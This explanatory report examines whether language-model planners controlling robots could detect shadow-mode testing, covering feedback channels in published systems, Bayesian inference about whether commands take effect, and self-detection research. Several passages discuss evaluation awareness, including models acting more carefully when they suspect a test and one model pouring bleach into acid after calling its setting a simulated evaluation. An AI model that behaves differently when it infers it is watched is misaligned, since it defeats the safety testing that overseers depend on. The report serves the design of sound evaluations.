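# Whether language-model planners in robots can tell that their plans are not being carried out

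## How a language model directs a robot, and what shadow mode changes

Many robots now run on two layers of software. The upper layer is a language model, or a vision-language model that takes in camera images along with text, and it chooses what the robot should do next. The lower layer moves the robot. In shadow mode, engineers run the upper layer on live camera images but log its commands instead of passing them on, so they can study it without risk. The model keeps issuing commands while the robot does something else, or nothing, and the images may show the mismatch. If the model notices, it may behave differently, and the log will then no longer show how it would behave if its commands were carried out.

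### Two layers and the loop between them

The model in the upper layer is the planner. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to clear the counter. The planner receives a camera frame with a mug in it and writes "pick up the mug". A step like this is called a subgoal. The low-level policy, which may be a learned model or a conventional controller, turns the subgoal into movements of the arm and gripper. Most instructions people give are too coarse for a policy to act on directly. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of "make me a sandwich", which a planner breaks into opening the bread bag, picking up two slices and so on.

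The survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that people can read what passes between the layers of this design and that each layer can work without the other. Many research groups build only a planner and pair it with an existing policy. The same two properties make shadow mode easy to arrange, because a tester can disconnect the planner from the policy and keep the planner's sentence without moving the arm.

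The planner also has to receive information about what happened after a subgoal, which is called execution feedback. One kind is the output of a success detector, a component that judges whether a step has succeeded. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), the upper model does this before it moves on to the next step. Other kinds include a new camera frame and an updated scene description, which lists what is around the robot as text or structured data.

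*τ₀-VLA* (2026) describes the cycle for a robot model with the same two layers. The high-level part generates a subtask. The low-level part takes the subtask, the current camera views and the robot's joint readings, and produces a short run of actions. The robot executes them, and the resulting real observation goes into the next round. In the kitchen, the arm reaches out for a few seconds, a new frame shows the mug in the gripper, and the planner writes "put the mug in the sink".

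That return path makes the arrangement a closed loop, in which each decision affects the next observation. An open-loop planner writes its whole plan at the start and never revises it. Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, give three reasons this can fail on real robots: the plan may contain a mistake, the arm may carry out a correct plan badly, and the surroundings may change. They compared the two kinds of planner on four object-sorting tasks with three vision-language models, running fifty trials for each pairing of task and model. A planner that could revise its plan after a failed action put all the objects in place more often than an open-loop planner in all twelve pairings, by 21.7% on average, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Only the robot moved anything in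 these scenes, so the gain came from letting the model correct its own misplacements.

The planners in that experiment also did better when the prompt included the earlier plan and the outcome of each of its actions. Task completion was higher in 21 of 24 comparisons, significantly so in 13. The same prompt also gave the reason for replanning, which could only be that a set number of actions had been completed or that one had failed. Neither reason covers an action that was never sent to the robot.

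### Running the planner without giving it the robot

Shadow mode comes from self-driving cars. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to propose it explicitly for mass-produced vehicles, as a way of selecting which driving data to keep. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) develops a similar method. A human driver or an existing automated system drives the real car. The system under test receives the same sensor data and makes its own decisions at the same moments, but has no connection to the actuators, the hardware that steers, brakes and accelerates. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has a driving mode for this, in which the sensors and computers stay on while all actuator interfaces are electronically separate, so the software can run in what the builders call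 "ghost mode".

A tester can run a household robot's planner in shadow mode in two ways. Another program, or a person steering the arm from a distance (teleoperation), can move the robot while the software logs the planner's commands. Or the robot can stay still, with its cameras on and its motors off. Some researchers also use the term for tests on recorded data, where no robot or simulator executes the actions. In *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an arm's policy this way on observations from earlier demonstrations, and compared the effort and energy of its predicted actions with limits derived from those demonstrations.

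Testers accept a robot that does not follow the planner because shadow mode combines the absence of risk in simulation with the validity of a field trial, as Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) describe in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*. This combination is hard to get any other way. For safety-critical systems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using shadow mode after the simulator and before a limited release, when the new system's actions are first carried out.

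Another reason to use shadow mode with language-model planners is that asking them what they would do is a poor substitute. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six vision-language models instructions that were harmless in wording but dangerous in the scene. In one task, the model had to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free space was a child's toy box. When the models gave a single answer or a complete plan, they chose the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes. When they issued commands one at a time and received the results, they chose it in 69 of 120. Across all eleven tasks, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated arm, and the whole increase came from the three models with openly available weights. In shadow mode, a planner's command to put the knife in the toy box is logged but not carried out.

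It is less certain that shadow mode would bring out the behaviour that Alt saw, because Alt's loop was closed and the loop in shadow mode is open. A planner in shadow mode still counts as closed-loop under the definition that Wang, Karnik and colleagues use, since it makes new plans from updated information, but its decisions no longer affect that information. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses "open-loop" for this case, a simulation in which a script drove the car at a fixed throttle while three driving programs received the sensor data with their own control disabled. A planner in shadow mode works as though its decisions took effect, and unless somebody tells it otherwise, it could find out only from the content of its feedback.

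This difficulty also arises in car testing. If the system under test would have braked but the real driver did not, the sensors from then on take their measurements from a place where the tested system would not have been. Wang corrects for this with a coordinate transformation and gives each virtual vehicle a set lifetime. A coordinate transformation is not enough in a kitchen, where the plan may assume that the gripper is holding a mug when it is actually empty.

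### What the next camera frame can show

In the kitchen example, the planner is now running in shadow mode. When it writes "pick up the mug", the software logs the order but does not send it to the low-level policy. The planner then receives the next frame.

The next observation may show the mug exactly where it was, which looks to the planner like a failed grasp. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, discuss a nearly identical event, in which a gripper closes without securing a cup, and point out that the outcome does not reveal the cause. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may not suit the cup, or the movement may have come too late. Another possible cause is that the order was logged but never carried out, though a planner has little reason to consider this first. The arm's position is a clue, because the arm would often be near the mug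 after a missed grasp but would not have moved at all with the motors off. However, an arm can also stay still for ordinary reasons. The motion planner that Wang, Karnik and colleagues used as the lower layer rejects any path that would bring the arm into unintended contact with an object, and the arm then stays where it was.

The frame might instead show the arm wiping the counter with a cloth because a person is steering it. This is much harder to mistake for a slip by the low-level policy, since a fumbled grasp rarely turns into competent wiping. The rest of the planner's input need not change, however. *Nautilus* (2026) describes robot-learning software in which a human teleoperator and a policy supply actions through the same robot interface, so images and joint readings could arrive in their usual format. The planner might still infer that the low-level policy had misinterpreted its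 instruction, or that a person had stepped in after a fault, since Gao and colleagues list human takeover among the safety mechanisms for robots of this kind.

A third possibility is that the mug is in the gripper because the teleoperator also wanted to clear the counter and also began with the mug. The next observation then matches what the planner ordered, so the planner has no mismatch to detect and will record a success it did not cause. The more often the planner and the active controller choose the same step, the longer this can go on, so a capable planner running beside a capable teleoperator may get very little evidence that its orders are not being carried out. Small differences would remain, such as the side from which the arm approached, but the order "pick up the mug" leaves those to the low-level policy anyway.

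### Step failure, dead orders and the suspicion of a test

A planner could draw different conclusions from frames like these. The most modest, which takes only a single mismatch, is that this step failed. Designers want planners to draw it, because the usual response is to try again. In a shadow run, even this otherwise harmless response spoils part of the record. If the robot stands still, the log may fill with orders to pick up the same mug, and the tester never learns what the planner would have done once it had the mug.

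One frame cannot support the much larger claim that the planner's orders in general have no effect on the robot. The planner would need to see a mismatch after each of several subgoals, preferably unlike one another. If "pick up the mug", "open the drawer" and "turn towards the window" all fail, a slippery mug or a weak gripper becomes a less likely explanation than a break between the layers. The wiping arm would speed up the inference, since it shows that the motors work and that commands are reaching them from somewhere. Coincidences like the lifted mug would slow it down. The planner must also have its earlier orders and their results in its input, which depends on the design. The models in Alt's simulator received camera frames from only their last three turns, and none of their own earlier reasoning. A planner that reached this conclusion might stop, report a fault or ask for help.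 It might also become careless about orders it believes have no effect, which would mislead a tester more than saying nothing would.

A planner can't tell from camera images alone that it is being tested, because the images don't show what people intend. A loose cable, an emergency stop, a colleague who has taken over the arm and a shadow test can all produce the same images. To conclude that the cause is a test, the planner needs other evidence, such as a phrase in its prompt, a scene that looks staged, or knowledge from its training data that engineers run such tests. Researchers call a model's recognition that someone is testing it evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. Alt treats it as a possible threat to the validity of safety evaluations, since a model that is careful because it suspects a test may be less careful in service. In *SayDo*, the three open-weight models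 acted unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out its answer) suggested such a suspicion, but this correlation doesn't establish whether the suspicion caused the caution.

Alt found such suspicions more often when the models gave a single answer or a complete plan, with nothing to carry out, than when they issued commands one at a time and received the results. They also occurred in the simulator, where one model called its surroundings a simulated evaluation and then poured bleach into acid with an arm that carried out its commands. A planner can therefore suspect a test even when all its commands work, and it can also notice that its commands have no effect and blame a fault such as a loose cable. So someone reading the traces can't treat a remark that the kitchen looks like an evaluation as proof that the planner has detected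 shadow mode, or a complaint that the arm doesn't respond as proof that it suspects a test.

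## What published robot systems tell their planners

What a planner in shadow mode could notice depends on the feedback its designers give it. Some early systems gave their language models none. SayCan, which ran a mobile robot in an office kitchen, weighed a language model's preference for each possible step against an estimate of whether the robot could carry out that step from where it stood, but the language model received no report of how any step had gone. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) points out that this sort of planner assumes every step succeeds. If engineers ran SayCan in shadow mode, its language model would have no way to detect it.

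### Success flags and scene text

Huang and colleagues gave the language model three kinds of feedback, all as text. Their models could not take in images, so other programs, and sometimes people, described the outcome in words and added the description to the prompt before the model chose its next step.

The prompt reported the results of success detection in a few words. On a real table with blocks and toy fruit, the software added "Successful action: True" or "Successful action: False" after each order. In the kitchen, it wrote "[success: no]" after a failed step and nothing after a successful one. A planner with the kitchen prompt treats a missing failure message as success, so if a tester disconnected the success detector along with the motors, the planner would treat every logged order as completed.

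The planner receives passive scene description without requesting it. In the kitchen, the description listed visible objects, for example "[scene: coke can, apple]". In a simulated version of the table, it listed the parts of the goal that were currently met, so when a tower fell over, the list no longer included the finished levels.

Active scene description answers a question that the planner itself has asked. In one example dialogue that the researchers put in the prompt, the robot asks whether it has emptied a drawer, and a person replies that the coke is still there.

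Robots finished many more tasks when their planners received feedback. On the real table, the researchers added random errors to the arm's aim. A planner given only a list of objects at the start succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list after every action raised this to 45%, success flags without updated lists gave 40%, and the two together gave 90%, though these averages come from only ten runs. In the kitchen, over 120 evaluations, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks. Adding success flags raised that to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%. When people interfered with the robot so that its skills failed, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks, while the planner with flags completed 44.4%. People supplied the kitchen's object lists, so that part of the gain depended on better perception than the robot had.

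The kitchen's success detector estimated the probability that a step had succeeded from the wording of the order and camera images taken before and after the step, without checking whether the robot had received the order. If the probability was high enough, a second model looked at the same two images and picked the best match from all the robot's skills. The software counted a success only if this was the skill the planner had ordered. In shadow mode, if the planner ordered the robot to pick up a mug and a teleoperator picked it up, the detector would report success. If the teleoperator opened a drawer instead, the planner would receive "[success: no]", the same message as after any fumbled grasp.

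The prompts also contained worked examples in which every order marked as failed succeeds by the third attempt, so a planner that follows the pattern will keep trying for a while. It may also need outside help to find the cause of a failure. In one demonstration, the robot could not lift a purple block that the researchers had deliberately made too heavy. The planner proposed finding a lighter block after it received the hint "the purple block is too heavy", which a yes-or-no flag can't convey. In some runs the planner ignored its feedback and ordered skills on objects that were not in the scene. These were 2022 language models, so such lapses may be rarer now.

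### Planners that watch the robot themselves

Many current planners take in images directly, and some have no separate success detector. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, the upper model calls the low-level policy as a tool, gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and judges the result itself. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a total failure rate of 22% on long tasks. Errors of success detection, where the system ended a step too early or too late, accounted for 4 percentage points of this. Bad plans and failures of the low-level policy accounted for 9 points each.

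The low-level policy in that system can also reason in words and recover from problems without help. In one run, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the policy's next written thought was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. A planner above such a policy should therefore allow for occasional arm movements that the planner did not order, even when the connection works.

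Google released a newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner follows continuous video to track progress and adapt when something goes wrong. Developers declare low-level policies or navigation software as tools that it can call. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the robot can correct itself if a step fails during tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

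Video shows much that a success flag leaves out. If a planner told the arm to get the mug and the arm opened a drawer instead, the planner could now detect the mistake from the video. It may not do so reliably, since ER 2 placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task only 57.4% of the time in Google's own tests.

Hansen and Xu also tested ER 2 with a real low-level policy, a simulated one and a person steering the robot remotely (a teleoperator). All three carried out ER 2's instructions. So even when an arm moves as though a person were steering it, the planner may still be fully in control. In a shadow test, however, a teleoperator would follow their own plan.

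Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a comparable two-layer system that the company built with Spot, its four-legged robot. A Gemini Robotics model controlled the robot through a small set of scripts for navigating, capturing images, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them down. Because taking a picture is itself a tool call, logging every call and executing none would leave the planner without new images. A shadow test would therefore have to run the camera and recognition scripts and hold back the ones that move the robot. Some of the planner's calls would then work normally while others had no visible effect.

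### What a tool call returns

Google's developer documentation contains complete programs, which show exactly what ER 2 receives after a function call. In the *Task orchestration* example, the model has to put a blue block into an orange bowl. It receives one image of the table and a prompt that begins by describing it as a robotic arm. It can call one function to move the arm to given coordinates and another to open or close the gripper.

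There is no arm. Both functions only print a line on the developer's screen, such as "Mock Robot: Closing gripper". The word "mock" never reaches the model, which receives the same result after every call:

`{"status": "success"}`

This text is a fixed string that the program sends regardless of what the function did. If the model called a function that did not exist, the program would print "Unknown function" and still return a success. The model then chooses its next call, and this repeats for up to fifteen rounds without the model receiving a second image. In the sample output, the model makes nine calls and then reports that it has picked up the block and placed it in the bowl.

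Google offers any developer an example in which a planner issues orders that move nothing. The sample output is not evidence that ER 2 would overlook a shadow test, because everything it received was consistent with a working arm. A shadow test with live cameras would supply the frames missing from this example.

Google's *Robotics with streaming* adds those camera frames. Its program has a placeholder where developers put their own robot control. Until they do, the placeholder prints the name of the call and returns the same success message. Google requires physical actions to be "blocking", meaning that the model waits for the robot to finish before it chooses the next step. A real robot might need half a minute to reach another room, but the placeholder returns its message at once. A logging program that did the same would report that the robot had arrived before the camera could have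 shown it moving.

The model receives at most one camera frame per second. A frame alone does not make the model respond, so Google suggests a "heartbeat", a short text that the program sends with the newest frame every second. During a task, this text contains instructions to acknowledge if the current step is progressing correctly, issue the next step if the current one is complete, and inform the user if the whole goal is achieved. It has no instruction for a step that is going badly. If a robot told to pick up a mug stood still, the planner would keep receiving frames of the untouched mug with no instruction for how to respond.

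The planner would also have to deal with a contradiction if the logging program had returned a success for "pick up the mug". The same contradiction can arise with a working robot, because a developer may have written the low-level software to return "success" when the arm finishes moving, whether or not the gripper is holding anything. Google's examples leave it to the developer to decide what "success" means. None of their messages distinguishes a step that the robot tried and failed from one that it never received.

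### When the software consults the planner again, and what the planner remembers

A planner can react to a mismatch between its plan and what the robot does only if the software calls it again. In a review of closed-loop planners published with their sorting experiment, Wang and colleagues report that most systems replan either after every action or only when an action fails or needs intervention. Hi Robot, a two-layer system that adjusts its plans using camera images, is in the second group.

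In shadow mode, if the logging program reported every order as successful, a system that replans only after failures would take one complete plan from the planner and never ask it for another. The planner would then have no chance to notice that its plan was not being carried out. If the program reported failures instead, the system would consult the planner after each one.

Frequent replanning did little to improve performance in the experiment. Wang and colleagues compared three intervals between plan revisions: two actions, half the number of actions the task required, and the full number. Planners that revised every two actions completed the most trials in 10 of 12 pairings of model and task, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

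Including the previous plan and its outcomes in the prompt made more difference. Where this helped, task completion rose by an average of 28.2%. Without that history, each request for a new plan was an independent query with no record of earlier instructions, and some planners did much worse. On a task of putting fruit on a plate and everything else in a basket, Llama-4-Maverick, when revising its plan every two actions, completed 59% of trials with the earlier plan in its prompt and none without it.

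Even when the prompt in this experiment included an earlier plan, it held only the most recent one, with the outcome of each action. It also explained that the remaining actions of an old plan were not executed "by design", because the software had stopped to ask for a new plan, so an unexecuted action was not necessarily a sign of a fault. Planners given the earlier plan were also more likely to stick to it. They introduced fewer new violations of the task's rules, but in 16 of 24 comparisons they also corrected fewer existing ones, significantly so in six. A planner could therefore be shown a series of failures and still repeat the same order.

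Other designs keep more of the task's history. The prompt in Huang and colleagues' kitchen listed every order in the current task and marked the failures, so two failed attempts at a water bottle appeared one above the other. In Google's block-and-bowl program, each request refers back to the one before it, which preserves the whole exchange. The streaming program keeps a single session open for the whole task, but the model's context window limits how much that session can hold. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), gives a window of up to 128,000 tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input. Orders, results, frames and speech all share that window, and one heartbeat per second adds 300 frames and prompts in five minutes.

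Less is clear about Gemini Robotics 1.5, but two of its test tasks required the system to memorise an arrangement of objects and restore it later. It must therefore keep some record of earlier scenes, though not necessarily of its own orders.

### What each channel would carry in shadow mode

The entries in the table below are this report's inferences from these designs, not measured results. They assume that the tester changes none of the planner's inputs except the return value, which the logging program has to supply. No single planner receives all six channels, and joint readings in particular often reach only the lower layer. Google DeepMind lists text, images, video and audio as the inputs of ER 2, so a developer would have to give it joint angles as text.

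| Channel | A person or program moves the robot | The robot stands still | Recorded data, with no robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return value of a tool call | Whatever the logging program writes. A fixed "success" is true only when the active controller happens to complete the same step. | Whatever the logging program writes. A fixed "success" is false for every order that should move something. | A fixed text, or the result stored with the recording, which may belong to a different order. |
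| Success flag based on images | "Yes" if the active controller achieves the ordered step in time, otherwise "no". | "No" after nearly every order. | "Yes" if the recorded robot did the ordered step at that point, otherwise "no". |
| Scene text | An accurate description that changes in ways the planner did not order. | The same description each time, apart from recognition errors and things that people move. | A description of the recorded room, which changes as the recording does. |
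| Camera frames | Purposeful movement that may not fit the order. | A motionless arm and, if the camera is on the robot, an unchanging viewpoint. | Recorded movement, which continues even if the planner orders a stop. |
| Joint readings | Changing values that fit the images but may not fit the order. | Constant values. | Recorded values that fit the recorded images. |
| Human speech | Remarks meant for the active controller, and possibly talk about the test. | Remarks that the robot is not moving, and possibly talk about the test. | Recorded remarks. Nobody answers the planner's questions. |

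A motionless robot would give the planner the most consistent evidence that its orders were not being carried out. Orders to move the whole robot would probably reveal the problem soonest. A mug might stay on the counter because of a weak grip or for many other reasons, but a weak grip can't explain why the view from the robot's own camera does not shift at all after the planner orders "go to the sink". A robot with a fixed base and a fixed camera would never give the planner this clue.

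If an active controller were moving the robot, the channels would agree with one another far more, because frames, joint readings and scene text would all describe the same real movement. Only the planner's order would not match it. A planner that receives only a success flag would see a mix of successes and failures, which an unreliable low-level policy also produces.

Recorded data is also flawed because the planner's output can't affect it. The planner's input continues as before even when it outputs a stop command or a question. In a live setup, an active controller might pause by coincidence after the command, or a person in the room might answer the question.

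Speech is the only channel in the table that could state why a plan is not being carried out, and ER 2's streaming version accepts microphone audio. If an engineer says within earshot that the robot is only logging today, a planner that processes the remark would have the explanation. But speech can also conceal the test. If someone asks for the mug and the teleoperator brings it, that person may well say thank you, which would appear to confirm that the planner's command "pick up the mug" had been carried out.

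## What a planner could infer in principle from the results of its orders

On a working robot, the planner's orders succeed at some rate, s. In shadow mode the robot does not carry them out, but the ordered result can still appear, at some rate q, because the active controller (the person or program that moves the robot) sometimes happens to do the same thing. How much a planner could learn from its results depends on the gap between s and q. A handful of orders could raise serious doubt that they are being carried out if the gap is wide, but the planner might need well over a hundred if it is narrow.

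### Weighing a single result

Suppose the planner orders "pick up the mug" and the next frame shows the mug still on the counter. This mismatch has probability 1 − s on a working robot and 1 − q in shadow mode. The likelihood ratio, (1 − q)/(1 − s), is how many times as probable the mismatch is in shadow mode as on a working robot. If the frame shows the mug in the gripper instead, that match has a likelihood ratio of q/s.

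The planner can use Bayes' rule to turn these ratios into a degree of belief. It starts with prior odds, which reflect how common shadow runs are, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new result. If q is smaller than s, each mismatch raises the odds of shadow mode and each match lowers them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let s be 0.8 and let one run in a hundred be a shadow run, so that the prior odds of shadow mode are 1 to 99. If the active controller rarely does what the planner ordered and q is 0.1, each mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Three mismatches in a row multiply them by about 91, which raises the probability of shadow mode from 1% to about 48%.

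Counting runs gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are shadow runs, and about 73 of those begin with three mismatches. The other 9,900 use a working robot, which fails three times in a row at the start of about 79 runs (0.8%). A planner that starts with three mismatches is therefore in one of about 152 runs, of which about 73 are shadow runs.

If the active controller usually does what the planner would have done, with q at 0.7, each mismatch multiplies the odds that the planner's orders are not being carried out by only 1.5. Three mismatches in a row raise the probability to about 3%.

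### How fast the evidence builds up

Real runs mix matches with mismatches, so it helps to know how much evidence an average step contributes. This is easy to calculate with the natural logarithm of each likelihood ratio, because the planner can add the logarithms instead of multiplying the ratios. The sum is measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so it takes about 4.6 nats to reach even odds from odds of 1 to 99.

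When q is 0.1, a mismatch adds 1.50 nats and a match subtracts 2.08. In shadow mode, nine steps in ten are mismatches, so the average gain is 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08, or about 1.15 nats per step, and the planner would reach even odds after about four steps. When q is 0.7, a mismatch adds 0.41 nats, a match subtracts 0.13, and matches are more than twice as common as mismatches. The average gain falls to 0.028 nats per step, and the planner would need about 163 steps to reach even odds.

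The table gives the same calculation for four values of q, with s at 0.8 and a prior of 1% throughout.

| q | Ratio for a mismatch | Ratio for a match | Probability of shadow mode after three mismatches | Average evidence per step in shadow mode | Steps to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.125 | 48% | 1.15 nats | about 4 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 | 21% | 0.38 nats | about 12 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 3% | 0.028 nats | about 163 |
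| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0 | never |

These step counts assume an average pace, but single runs would vary widely. With q at 0.7, chance would typically shift the total by about 3 nats in either direction over 163 steps, so a planner might reach even odds much sooner or much later than it would at that pace.

In the last row, q equals s, and neither matches nor mismatches carry any information. This would happen if a teleoperator always chose the step the planner ordered and completed it exactly as often as the low-level policy would. An equally skilled teleoperator who chose the ordered step seven times in eight would give a q of 0.7.

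If q is higher than s, each success is evidence for shadow mode. Suppose the planner's only feedback is a message that reports success after every call, as in Google's example programs. In shadow mode q is then 1. If the planner knew that a working robot would report a failure one time in five, each success would multiply the odds of shadow mode by 1.25, and 21 successes in a row would bring them to about even. But the planner could also explain that record by supposing that the robot was better than expected, or that "success" only meant the software had accepted the call.

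q also varies from order to order. A teleoperator clearing a counter is quite likely to pick up a mug at about the time the planner orders it, but much less likely to do something odd, so the results of unusual orders are more informative than those of routine ones. This is one reason testers might consider what keeps q high when they design the test.

### Faults, delays and other people at the controls

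The comparison so far has only two hypotheses, a working robot and a shadow run. It already allows for failed grasps, which are why s is less than 1. It leaves out a broken motor, a slow connection and a person taking over the arm during ordinary service, which can also produce a run of mismatches. These causes differ in what the robot does after each order.

| Explanation | After "pick up the mug" | Over several different orders |
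|---|---|---|
| The skill failed | The arm reaches for the mug and misses or drops it. | Most other orders succeed. |
| An actuator is broken | A joint, the gripper or the whole robot stays still. | Every order that needs the broken part fails. |
| The robot responds late | Nothing happens at first, and then the arm picks up the mug. | Results match earlier orders better than the latest one. |
| A person has taken over | The arm moves purposefully, perhaps towards something else. | Results match the orders until the takeover, and afterwards only by coincidence. |
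| Shadow mode, robot at rest | The arm stays still. | No order that needs movement succeeds. |
| Shadow mode, robot in use | The arm moves purposefully, perhaps towards something else. | Results match the orders only by coincidence, from the beginning. |

If a robot stands still after an order, that suggests a fault rather than a fumbled grasp, while purposeful movement without orders suggests another controller. A delay is easy to mistake for either. Suppose the planner tells the robot to pick up a mug and then open a drawer, but the arm is one step behind. The planner sees no movement after the first order and a lifted mug after the second. If it compares each frame only with its latest order, it would count two mismatches even though the robot is carrying out every order.

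Two pairs of rows in the table are nearly identical. A robot parked for a shadow run looks like one whose motors have lost power, and a teleoperator in a shadow run looks like a person who has taken over after a fault. Timing may help distinguish the second pair, since a takeover often comes partway through a task, when the planner already has a record of successful orders. It doesn't help if the person was already steering when the planner started.

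When two explanations predict the same observations, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so further observations don't change their relative odds. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 2% of runs begin with every motor dead and 1% are shadow runs with the robot at rest. After enough motionless frames, the planner could be almost certain that the robot was not carrying out its orders. But dead motors would still be twice as probable as a shadow run, so the probability of shadow mode could never rise above one third. The 48% in the earlier example is also too high, because a planner that considered faults and takeovers would have to divide that probability among all the explanations under which its orders are not carried out.

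A planner also can't infer from its results why an arm was disconnected. The frames are the same whether an engineer unplugs the arm for a test or a cleaner unplugs it by accident, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the planner can't tell that it is being tested.

### How people and robots recognise their own effects

Psychologists have long used the comparator model to explain how people tell their own movements from movements caused by something else. As *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) explains the model, a goal such as turning on a light leads the brain to issue a motor command. A copy of the command goes to a forward model, which predicts what the person will see and feel. If the actual sensations match the prediction, the person feels in control, and the feeling weakens as the mismatch grows. *What Is the Sense of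 Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes a second comparison, between the state the person wanted and the body's actual state. A mismatch there triggers a corrected command.

Planners have rough counterparts to both comparisons. An earlier order that is still in the prompt serves as the copied command, and a planner that orders another grasp of the mug after the first one fails is correcting towards its goal. To suspect that the robot isn't carrying out its orders, a planner has to compare the result with a prediction of what a working arm would probably have done.

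Much of the comparator model's influence comes from Christopher Frith's work on schizophrenia. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (Lukitsch, 2025) recounts how Frith used the model to explain why some patients feel that an outside force controls their thoughts or movements. He proposed that the mechanism that matches predicted with actual effects is disrupted in these patients, so their own actions feel foreign to them. Some stroke patients make the opposite error. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* describes patients who are unaware that one side of their body is paralysed, some of whom claim to be moving a limb while it lies still.

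Healthy people can make a milder version of this mistake. Schreiner and colleagues asked participants to hit a target on a screen by moving a pen, with the cursor invisible and the arm hidden under a cloth. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but when the pen landed near the target's edge, the colour was sometimes false. Participants then rated how responsible they felt for the colour. Their ratings depended on whether the target turned green, and hardly at all on whether the movement had been accurate. Under the comparator model, a false green after a miss should instead have felt wrong, because the predicted result of the movement was a miss.

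If planners judged their results this way, a planner in shadow mode would count any mug that a teleoperator happened to pick up as its own result. Language models may not judge as people do, and the experiment used small movements with little other feedback. But it does show that an agent can reliably notice unwanted results without reliably sensing which results it caused.

Roboticists have written programs that compare a robot's commands with their effects. *Self Detection In Robots* draws on theories of infant development in which a child learns what belongs to its body from the sensations that reliably follow its commands to move. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, built such a program for Nico, a humanoid robot with the proportions of a one-year-old. For every object in view, Nico compared three explanations of its motion. The object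 might be part of the robot, and so should move when the robot's motors did. It might be a person or animal, whose movements have causes that the robot can't observe. Or it might be inanimate and only seem to move because of noise in the camera image.

The robot Nico watched its own arm for four minutes and learned how often it should see motion under each explanation. It saw its arm moving in 73% of observations when the motors were running and in 11% when they were not. Inanimate objects appeared to move 2% of the time. The program multiplied these probabilities from one observation to the next, just as a planner would multiply its likelihood ratios. At these rates, seeing an object move while the motors run is about 36 times more probable if the object is the robot's arm than if it is inanimate. Seeing it stay still while they run is about 3.6 times more probable if it is inanimate.

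The robot Nico recognised its arm in a mirror after a single complete movement in each of 20 repetitions, and correctly judged one of the researchers to be someone else. Its confidence in the mirror image sometimes dipped, which Gold and Scassellati attributed to the slight lag between the start of a motor's movement and the first visible motion. They also treated delay as a source of information, describing in *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* a robot that recognises its own motion by how long it takes to follow a command.

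Nico's three explanations correspond closely to a planner's. An arm that moves when the planner orders it to is its own, an arm that moves at other times belongs to someone else, and an arm that never moves can be treated as an inanimate object. But Nico had an advantage, because sensors reported whether its motors had stopped, while a planner in shadow mode has only its orders to compare with the images. If designers gave it joint readings and it compared those with the images instead, it would mistake a teleoperated arm for its own, since the joint readings and the images agree no matter who is steering.

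### How much information the orders carry

A planner could also check whether knowing its order helps it predict what happens next. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* uses this idea to model how people judge whether they have control. A "Spectator" model predicts the next state of the world from the current state alone, while an "Actor" model also uses the person's action. The more the two predictions differ, the more control the person seems to have. In the kitchen, if "pick up the mug" and "open the drawer" are followed by the same mixture of frames, knowing the order doesn't improve the prediction, and the planner has no evidence that it has any control.

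Information theory offers a precise measure of this. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information it could send from its actuators, through the environment, to its own sensors. This is the maximum of the mutual information I(A; S) over all ways of choosing actions, where A is the action and S is the later sensor reading. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other.

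*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that, in a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states it can reach. A planner with four possible orders that lead to four different frames has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a tester disconnects the planner from the robot, the next frame is the same whichever order the planner gives, so its empowerment is zero.

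Salge and colleagues interpret zero empowerment to mean that an agent has no influence on the world, or none that it can perceive. A planner may therefore have zero empowerment because nobody carries out its orders, or because it cannot observe their effects, even if its influence is large. SayCan's language model received no feedback, so it was in the second situation even when the robot was working properly.

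The usual version of empowerment assumes an open-loop agent, so a planner that looks at each new frame needs the closed-loop version. Closed-loop empowerment is always at least as large, because an agent that can react to what it sees can also ignore it (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, 2026). In shadow mode both versions are zero, because nothing the planner orders affects the next frame.

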